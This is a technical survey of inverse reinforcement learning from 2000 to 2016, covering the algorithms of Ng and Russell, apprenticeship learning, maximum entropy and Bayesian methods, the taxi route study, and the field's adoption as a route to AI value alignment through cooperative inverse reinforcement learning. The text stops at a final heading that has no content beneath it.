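# Inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning, 2000 to 2016, and their use as a route to value learning

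## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. The term also refers to the methods researchers have developed since 2000 to solve this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Economists have long inferred people's utilities from their choices, and control engineers have long studied a similar problem called inverse optimal control. IRL concerns sequences of actions, in which an action may be worth taking only for what it makes possible later.

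### Rewards, policies and values

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice with five parts. For a driver on the way home, the states might be moving on the motorway, queuing on the motorway, driving on a side road and being at home. The actions are staying on the motorway and turning off. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, staying on the motorway might lead to a queue three times in ten. A reward function gives each state a number that measures how good it is to be there. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there.

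A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "turn off whenever the traffic stops". The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward. With a discount of 0.5, for instance, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Standard algorithms can compute an optimal policy when all five parts of the model are given.

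Now suppose that a passenger knows the roads and watches the driver turn off at every queue, but does not know how much the driver minds queueing compared with taking a longer route. The passenger knows the policy and the transition probabilities but not the reward. Inferring the reward is the inverse problem. One reason to solve it is to avoid writing the reward by hand. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a designer who did this for driving would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

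The passenger also needs some assumption about how reward and behaviour are connected. The simplest is that the demonstrator (the person or agent under observation, whom many papers call the expert) always takes the best action. Real drivers do not, and much of the later literature assumes a noisily rational demonstrator instead, who chooses better options more often but not always:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

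Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions available to the demonstrator. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely. If the demonstrator has two actions whose values differ by 1, it picks the better one about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$. Under this model a mistake is still evidence about the reward, and small mistakes are more common than large ones.

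### Where the problem came from

In 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one use he had in mind was modelling humans and animals, whose rewards are hard to specify. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the first three algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

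Ng and Russell gave two motives. One was the scientific aim of finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Biologists had already used reinforcement learning to model how bees forage and how songbirds learn to sing, and lecture slides from McGill University cite both as the paper's examples. The other motive was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from demonstrations. The machine could copy the demonstrator's actions directly, but Ng and Russell held that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

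AI safety was not among the original motives for IRL. The connection came later, largely through Russell. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Owain Evans and a co-author single him out as the most notable advocate of IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. The mathematics from 2000 therefore addresses a narrower problem than the one later readers applied it to.

### Which rewards fit the behaviour

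Ng and Russell began by characterising every reward function that would make an observed policy optimal. Suppose that the observer knows the whole policy, and label the demonstrator's choice $a^*$ in every state. Let $P_{a^*}$ be a table with one row for each state, where the row lists the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes $a^*$. Let $P_a$ be the same table for some other action $a$, and write the rewards of all the states as a column $R$. The column of values, $V$, then satisfies

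$$V = R + \gamma P_{a^*} V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} R$$

In the first equation, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the state the policy leads to next. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inverse adds up the discounted rewards from every step: $R$ now, $\gamma P_{a^*} R$ one step later, $\gamma^2 P_{a^*}^2 R$ after that, and so on.

The policy is optimal exactly when, from every state, $a^*$ leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. The reward of the present state drops out of the comparison, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, spells out in a short proof for students. The driver in a queue has already suffered the queue, whichever way the car turns next. Putting the expression for $V$ into the comparison gives Ng and Russell's condition:

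$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Read from the right, the formula converts a candidate reward into values under the demonstrator's policy, then measures how much better the next state is, on average, after $a^*$ than after $a$. Each row corresponds to a state, so the inequality must hold in every state.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes. If $R = 0$, the left-hand side is zero whatever the tables contain, so it is never less than zero. An agent that gets no reward in any state has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so whatever it does is optimal. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) observe that no number of experiments, in any number of environments, can rule out this solution.

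A reward of zero everywhere is the most extreme case of underdetermination, the fact that the same behaviour is consistent with many different reward functions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, changes no choice in any environment, and Amin and Singh compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. The more serious problem is that rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere can have the same optimal policy in the one environment the observer has seen. The driver who turns off at every queue may hate queues, dislike them only mildly, or simply enjoy the side road.

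### Choosing one reward among many

Since the condition leaves a whole set of candidates, Ng and Russell needed a rule for picking one. They preferred rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best by as wide a margin as possible, and, other things being equal, rewards that are small and sit on few states. Their programme is to maximise

$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a^*} \big[(P_{a^*}(s) - P_a(s))\,V\big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

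subject to the optimality condition and to a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of any single reward. $P_a(s)$ is the row of the table for state $s$, so the first sum adds up, over all states, the gap between the chosen action and its closest rival. The limit is necessary because doubling every reward would double every gap, and the programme would have no maximum. The second sum is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A computer can solve the whole thing efficiently, since it reduces to a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear.

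Both preferences are heuristics, and a small example shows how much they affect which reward is inferred. The example world has two states, A and B. From either state, the agent can move to the other or stay where it is. The discount factor is 0.5, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The demonstrator always goes to B and stays there.

Staying in B forever is worth $V(B) = 2R(B)$. Starting in A, the demonstrator collects $R(A)$ and then moves to B, so $V(A) = R(A) + 0.5 \times 2R(B) = R(A) + R(B)$. Going to B is optimal when $V(B) \ge V(A)$, which simplifies to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. Every reward that satisfies this inequality fits the behaviour, including 0.9 for A and 1 for B, −1 for A and −0.2 for B, and zero for both.

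The gap between going to B and going to A is $R(B) - R(A)$ in each of the two states, so the programme maximises

$$2\,[R(B) - R(A)] - \lambda\,(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)$$

Each unit by which $R(B)$ rises above zero, or $R(A)$ falls below it, adds 2 to the objective and subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is less than 2, the objective is highest at the limits, where $R(A) = -1$ and $R(B) = 1$. If $\lambda$ is more than 2, it is highest when the reward is zero everywhere. (At exactly 2 there is a tie.) The same behaviour yields the strongest preference for B that the limits allow when $\lambda = 1.9$ and no preference when $\lambda = 2.1$, so the inferred reward depends partly on the penalty.

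With two states, the programme makes no real mistake except when it returns zero, because rewards of −1 and 1 are equivalent to 0.9 and 1 in other units, by the argument about dollars and cents. This no longer holds with three states. Suppose we add a state C, the agent can move freely among all three, and the demonstrator again always goes to B. From this behaviour we can infer that B is at least as good as A and C, but not how A compares with C. The programme nonetheless gives A and C the same reward, which is −1 when $\lambda$ is below 1.5 and zero when it is above. It would give the same result for a demonstrator who greatly preferred A to C.

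Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that every problem of this form has a critical penalty, like the cut-off at 2, at and above which zero is an optimal answer. They recommend setting $\lambda$ slightly below it to get the simplest reward that is still informative. They also note that a demonstrator who pursues one subgoal after another may act in ways that no fixed reward except a constant one makes optimal, and the programme is then likely to return zero.

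### From whole policies to samples of behaviour

The programme needs the complete policy and a finite list of states, and an observer of real behaviour rarely has either. Ng and Russell's second algorithm handles infinitely many states. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state such as a car's speed, and searches for the weights. It checks the optimality condition only at a sample of states and penalises violations instead of forbidding them, because the chosen features may not be able to express a reward that makes the policy exactly optimal.

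The third algorithm does not require a known policy and works instead from trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of the discounted feature totals it produces. The observer can estimate those totals by averaging over trajectories. The algorithm starts with one randomly chosen policy for comparison. It looks for weights that make the demonstrator's value exceed that policy's value by as much as possible, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the comparison list. It then looks for new weights that favour the demonstrator over the whole list, and repeats this for many rounds. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) calls the method not very practical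 or efficient but an important first step.

Ng and Russell tried each algorithm on a small simulated task. In the first, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid from the lower-left corner to a reward in the upper-right corner, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. A larger penalty made the recovered reward simpler, as hoped, since only one square carries any reward. The second was the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward was −1 per step until it arrived. The algorithm built its estimate from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and the result captured the structure of the true reward.

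For the third algorithm, Ng and Russell used a continuous version of the grid, a unit square with a reward of 1 in one corner region and noisy moves of length 0.2. The policy that was optimal for the recovered reward differed from the true optimal policy in roughly 3% to 10% of the square. Even so, after about 15 rounds they found no statistically significant difference in the true reward the two policies earned.

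Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they ran the original programme on a 16 by 16 grid. The recovered reward only resembled the true one (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random guess scores about 0), but the policy it implied chose the right action in 94% of states. All of these demonstrators were simulated agents following a computed optimal policy, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the methods would work with human demonstrators.

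### Does the true reward matter?

In these tests, a somewhat wrong reward still produced behaviour nearly or entirely as good as the demonstrator's. Whether that is good enough depends on what the reward is for. Ramachandran and Amir, who gave the problem a Bayesian treatment in 2007, distinguish cases where someone wants to know the reward itself, for example to learn a person's preferences, from cases where the reward is only a step towards a policy. In the second kind of case, the observer may not need the true reward. Abbeel and Ng pursued this possibility in 2004 in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

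The main reason to find the true reward is that the environment may change. Arora and Doshi note that even a slight change can make a learned policy useless, while the reward behind it still applies. But this holds only if the reward is the right one. In the three-state world, a machine that takes over from the demonstrator with the reward that the programme recovered will go to B and do as well as anyone could. If B then closes, the machine has learned nothing that would help it choose between A and C. Later researchers disagree about whether a method has to be ready for that choice or only has to match the demonstrator while B stays open.

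## Performing as well as the demonstrator without knowing the true reward

As long as B stays open, a machine can earn as much as the demonstrator by going to B, without knowing how A compares with C. Abbeel and Ng turned this observation into a general method with a guarantee. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the learner knows the features but not the weights. For a driver, the features might be the car's lane, its distance from the nearest car and whether the two have just collided, and the weights are how much each of these matters. If the learner matches the demonstrator's features on average, it earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

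### Why matching features is enough

Let $\phi(s)$ be the list of $k$ features of state $s$, each between 0 and 1, and let $w$ be the true weights. The reward is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted feature totals that it produces on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

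As in Ng and Russell's third algorithm, the value of the policy is the weighted sum of these totals, $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every possible $w$. A learner will rarely match the demonstrator exactly, but a near match is nearly as good. If its feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$, then

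$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second step holds because Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, which means the length of $w$ is also at most 1.

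Underdetermination does no harm here, because the learner's and demonstrator's policies have the same value under all the candidate weights. The demonstrator does not have to be optimal, since the inequality holds for a bad driver's features as well as a good one's. The argument does make a demanding assumption, that the list of features is complete. If the demonstrator also cares about something that is not on the list, the learner may do worse, by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the largest reward the features leave out.

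### Finding a policy that matches

A learner cannot set its feature expectations directly, so it has to find policies that produce the ones it needs. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does this iteratively, much like Ng and Russell's, starting from a random policy. In each round, it finds the weight vector of length at most 1 that maximizes the demonstrator's margin over the best of the policies found so far, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to the list. It stops when this maximum margin is $\epsilon$ or less.

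The weights in each round are a guess at the reward. They only have to identify where the policies on the list still fall short of the demonstrator, so that the next policy can improve there. When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list performs at most $\epsilon$ worse than the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are.

The true weights determine which policy that is, and they are still unknown. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. The designer can look through the policies and choose an acceptable one. Alternatively, the learner can find the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations that is closest to $\mu_E$, and use each policy's share of that average as its probability. The learner then draws one policy at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

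Suppose, for example, that the two features are the shares of driving time in the right lane and in the middle lane, and that the demonstrator is at (0.6, 0.4). This might be someone who keeps right and pulls out to overtake. The first policy happens to stay in the right lane, at (1, 0). The weights that most favour the demonstrator over this policy penalise the right lane and reward the middle one, and the best policy for those weights never leaves the middle lane, at (0, 1). No weights now favour the demonstrator over both policies, so the algorithm stops. The closest average is an exact match:

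$$0.6 \times (1, 0) + 0.4 \times (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4)$$

On average, the car stays in the right lane for the whole trip six times out of ten and in the middle lane the other four, and it never overtakes. If the reward depends only on which lane the car is in, this mixture earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator's driving, yet neither policy behaves like the demonstrator. The only reward weights the algorithm used for planning also make the right lane the one to avoid, even though the demonstrator spent most of the time there.

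### How many demonstrations it takes

In practice the learner has to estimate $\mu_E$ from a sample of trajectories. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner ends up within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's performance if the number of trajectories $m$ satisfies

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 and a 0.05 chance of failure, the fraction is 30 / 0.01 = 3,000 and the logarithm of 600 is about 6.4, so about 19,200 demonstrations are enough. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the discounted total is at most 10, and an error of 1 is a tenth of that. The formula does not depend on the number of states, which helps with large problems, but halving the error quadruples the number of demonstrations.

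The bound covers the worst case, and the method needed far less data in Abbeel and Ng's tests. In one test, an agent moved around a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried a reward. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A simpler method, which copied the expert's action in squares that appeared in the demonstrations and guessed elsewhere, needed far more. This is probably because the learner had to work out only 64 weights, while the simpler method needed an action for each of the 16,384 squares.

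### Five styles of driving

Abbeel and Ng's second experiment used a single demonstration per task. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm had to reproduce each style from its recording. For a single trajectory, the formula above gives an error of about 140 when the largest possible total is 10, so it gives no guarantee here. The simulated car travelled at 56 miles an hour, faster than the other traffic, and could take any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. There were 15 features: five for the car's position and ten for its distance from the nearest car in its lane.

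The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred the right lane. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. A third driver kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid other cars, and a fourth drove beside the right lane and swerved back to hit them. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds of the algorithm and picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

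The nice demonstrator never collided with anyone, and the learner was in collision 0.01% of the time. The nasty demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learner 13.3%. The method copies bad driving as faithfully as good, as the derivation implies. The likeness was fairly loose in other respects, with the nasty demonstrator spending 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%. Abbeel and Ng claim only a qualitative match, since they never wrote down a true reward to score the policies against. A person who already knew what each style looked like also picked the policies by inspection, so the result depended partly on that person's knowledge.

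The weights mostly made sense, penalizing collisions in the nice style and rewarding them in the nasty one. But for the driver who ignored other cars, the weight on collisions was slightly positive. Abbeel and Ng point out that the theory does not guarantee that the weights are right.

### Choosing among the matches

The 60/40 mixture of lanes matches the demonstrator's features, but so do many other ways of driving. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object that Abbeel and Ng give no reason to prefer one match to another. Their companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), illustrates the problem with a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by circling the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges on a single trip, then avoiding interstates and bridges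 on all the others.

Their solution is to choose the distribution over paths that matches the features and is otherwise as even as possible. Entropy is a measure of this evenness. Any less even distribution would favour some paths for reasons that the features do not supply. When actions have certain outcomes, the maximum entropy solution is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

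Here $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ is the vector of feature totals along it, $\theta$ is the vector of weights, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The demonstrator is noisily rational in choosing among whole paths rather than single actions.

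If the car in the lane example can take either lane at every step, this method produces a policy that picks the right-hand lane with probability 0.6 each time. This is simpler than the mixture because there is only one policy, with one set of weights (up to a constant). The policy still does not drive like the demonstrator, because it changes lanes at random rather than to overtake. It cannot do better because the features do not include whether there is a slow car ahead.

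To fit the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the probability of the demonstrated paths. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The first term is the average feature totals of the demonstrations, and the second is the expected totals under the model. If drivers average 136 miles of interstate and the model predicts 100, the difference is positive and the weight on interstates goes up. The adjustments stop when the two terms are equal. The model then matches the demonstrator's feature totals, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to it too. When outcomes are certain, the function has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

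A city has too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the second term in two passes. The first pass works backwards from the destination, summing the exponentiated rewards of all the onward routes from each junction. The probability of taking an exit is the share of that sum from routes that begin with it. The second pass works forwards from the starting point, using these probabilities to calculate the expected number of times each road is used under the model.

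### Whole routes or single turns

Other methods of the time, including Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian one, applied the exponential to each action separately. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, one road leads to route 3 and the other leads to a second junction, where routes 1 and 2 divide. The path-level model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-level model gives each road at the first junction 50%, because both lead to equally good routes, so route 3 gets 50% and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. If route 1 became slightly faster than the others, the action-level model would still give route 3 the highest probability, even though route 1 would be the best.

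This happens because the action-level model values a turn by the best route that follows it. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that step-by-step choices give the same path probabilities as maximum entropy if the value of a turn also reflects how many good options it keeps open. In the example, the road to two routes is then worth log 2 more than the road to one, and drivers take it two times out of three.

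One third each is not clearly the better prediction. As Tran and colleagues note, routes that share roads are not independent alternatives, and transport researchers have developed several corrections for the overlap. If routes 1 and 2 differed by only one side street, a driver might well see two options instead of three, and 25/25/50 would be more accurate.

### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model using GPS data they collected from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network as over 300,000 road segments and described each path by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained the models on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Each model was given a trip's start and end points and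 had to predict the route.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-level, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-level, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Path-level (maximum entropy) | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, chooses weights so that the demonstrated route scores better than the alternatives by a clear margin. All the methods that learned from the drivers did better than assuming that drivers take the fastest route. The path-level model did best, but it led the action-level model by only about one percentage point of distance. In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment, and the match rose to 82.6%.

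Later results suggest that the choice between path-level and action-level models matters less than the features. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on driving routes in nine metropolitan areas. With simple linear rewards, the path-level model matched 45.21% of routes exactly and the action-level model matched 45.24%. A much richer reward, with a neural network and a separate parameter for each road segment, raised both to about 50%.

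Performance also depends on implementation. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that the maximum entropy algorithm published in 2008 only approximates the expected features. On data from taxis in Porto, the 2008 algorithm did far worse than always taking the shortest route, while an exact algorithm for the same model did better.

The taxi study is better evidence than the simulations, because the demonstrators were people with habits and imperfect knowledge. But it measures only how well the models predict routes. It cannot show whether the weights are right, because nobody knows the drivers' true reward.

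### Later versions

The 2008 model works poorly when outcomes are random, because it treats good luck as something the agent can choose. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of a short cut that leads equally often to a reward of 1 or of −100, and a longer route that always leads to a reward of 1. The model may predict that an agent will prefer the short cut. A 2010 version corrects this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at each step. In 2016, two methods extended the approach to neural networks. Guided cost learning, by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, reweights a sample of trajectories to avoid solving a full planning problem in every round. Generative adversarial imitation learning, by Ho and Ermon, trains a policy against a second network trained to distinguish its behaviour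 from the demonstrator's. The policy therefore learns to match how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, instead of a chosen list of features. The largest application is probably still Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues learned rewards for 200 million road segments from 110 million trips. Worldwide, the share of driving routes predicted exactly rose from 42.8%, with hand-tuned penalties, to 49.6%. One segment in Nottingham received a large positive reward because the map wrongly listed it as private and drivers used it anyway. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that this reward improves directions by correcting for the map error, and does not reflect a preference for that stretch of road.

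## Learning what a person wants and acting on it

A reward that corrects for a map error would mislead a planner deciding where the same drivers would like a new road. Matching a demonstrator also requires demonstrated behaviour, and in the three-state world there is none to match once B closes. A machine that acts for people for long enough will often have no behaviour to match, so many researchers have held that it needs the reward itself. Since behaviour rarely determines the reward, they add that the machine should track its uncertainty about it. The machine can then avoid actions that would be disastrous if its best guess were wrong, and it has a reason to find out more.

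### A probability for every reward

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir replaced the search for a single reward with a probability distribution over all of them. Their method starts from a prior, which gives each candidate reward a probability before the observer has seen any behaviour. Combining the prior with a noisily rational model of the demonstrator gives the posterior, the probabilities after the observer has seen the behaviour:

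$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

$D$ is the list of observed states and actions, and each factor is the probability of the demonstrator's choice if $R$ were the true reward. The factors multiply on the assumption that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout.

Suppose that there are two candidate rewards and two actions, left and right. Under one reward, going left is worth one unit more than going right, and under the other it is worth one unit less. The observer considers the two rewards equally likely and sets $\beta$, the demonstrator's reliability, to 1. When the demonstrator goes left, the probability of the reward that favours left becomes

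$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

Each further choice of left multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. After three such choices the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If the demonstrator then goes right once, the odds fall to about 7 to 1, or 88%. An observer who assumed perfect choices would have been certain after the first choice, and neither reward could have explained all four. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$, a single choice of left raises the probability to 99%.

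In the three-state world, if the prior treats A and C alike and the demonstrator only ever goes to B, the posterior leaves A as likely to be better than C as worse. Ng and Russell's programme gives A and C the same reward, so its output does not show whether the demonstrator is indifferent between them or the observer does not know which one the demonstrator prefers. Mistakes can help settle this, because a demonstrator who sometimes goes to C by mistake, but hardly ever to A, probably prefers C to A.

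With more than a few states there are too many rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm samples them with a random walk. At each step, it picks a neighbouring reward at random and moves to it if its posterior probability is higher than the current reward's. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current reward's. In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards approximates the posterior mean. To save time, the algorithm keeps the last optimal policy and revises it only when a new reward makes some other action better.

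Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps this takes grows only as the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They consider this harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But if $\beta$ stays fixed, smaller rewards imply a demonstrator who chooses almost at random, so the guarantee is narrower than it seems.

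Ramachandran and Amir also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. When the observer knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. The penalty $\lambda$ then represents a belief about how rare large rewards are. Ramachandran and Amir used a different prior for adventure games, in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. It links the rewards of similar states, and it recovered the reward better than priors without such links.

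A further theorem is that the best policy given the posterior is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the reward, so its average value over all the candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward. Acting on the mean can differ from acting on the most probable reward. Suppose a short cut is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while the ordinary route is worth 0. The short cut is better under the most probable reward, but its average value is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, so the machine should take the ordinary route.

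Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true reward, and its policies lost less value. This is mildly encouraging because neither demonstrator made exactly the kind of errors the model assumes, but both were close to optimal.

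### How the idea entered AI alignment

Ramachandran and Amir wanted to know rewards so they could model animal learning, poker opponents and economic preferences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to a similar problem because he was concerned about very capable machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked how to make such a machine pursue the goals people want it to, which he called the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists several of the options he considered, including writing the values out by hand, evolving them in artificial agents and training with reward signals. Another was value learning, in which the machine has a fixed goal of promoting whatever values fit a certain description and treats the content of those values as something to find out. Bostrom compared this to pursuing whatever is written in a sealed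 envelope. The comparison explains how a machine can have a fixed goal and still be uncertain what it should do, but it doesn't provide a method for learning what the values are.

In a 2014 comment on the website Edge, Russell warned that a system will often push variables that its objective leaves out to extremes, including ones that people care about. In a 2015 essay for Edge, he called IRL "one possibility" for value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objective match human values. For example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about when coffee is desirable. Russell expected this to be difficult because people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and their values vary from place to place. He drew hope from the vast record of what people do and what they think of each other's actions. He also argued that a cautious machine with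 a very broad prior over human values would consult people at length before it did anything serious.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) were similarly careful in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that IRL "may offer a viable approach" to systems that learn values while they run, and that other approaches could start from different models of human thinking. Russell was more confident in his talk *AI: The Story So Far*, where he stated on a slide that the algorithms and theorems for IRL were already in place. The best-known guarantee of the time, Abbeel and Ng's, covers only matching a demonstrator when the list of features is complete, which is far short of a guarantee about human values.

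The talk also set out three principles: the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* restates the principles with "preferences" in place of "values". He also argues that such a machine would let people switch it off because it is uncertain what they value.

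In August 2016, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to the center of $5,555,550 over five years, partly to help establish AI safety as a research field. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the center's focus as value alignment. These early writings gave reasons to study IRL as a route to human values, but no evidence that it would work.

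### A game between a human and a robot

The same year, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) argued that there are two flaws in the plan of using plain IRL to watch people, infer their reward and act on it. The first is that a robot that adopts its owner's reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the owner. This is easy to fix by defining the robot's objective as the reward the human receives.

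The other flaw is that IRL assumes the demonstrator does the task efficiently, as if alone, which is often a poor way to teach. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the heat. Standard IRL does not include this kind of teaching, or allow the robot to ask what a button does or try making a cup under supervision.

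Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) replaces the observer and the demonstrator with two players in a game, a robot and a human. They share a set of states, transition probabilities and a discount factor, and each has its own set of actions. The reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected discounted total reward. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach because both players receive more reward when the robot is better informed.

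Finding the best policies for two players with different information is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL is easier, because $\theta$ is the only thing that the players do not both know. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "fill the kettle if you want tea, otherwise wait". This turns the game into a single-agent problem with a hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The POMDP has one state for each combination of world state and value of $\theta$. The players can therefore act optimally using only the current world state and the robot's posterior over $\theta$.

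The POMDP may still be very hard to solve because there are so many possible rules. With three human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator chooses among $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules at every step.

### Paperclips and staples

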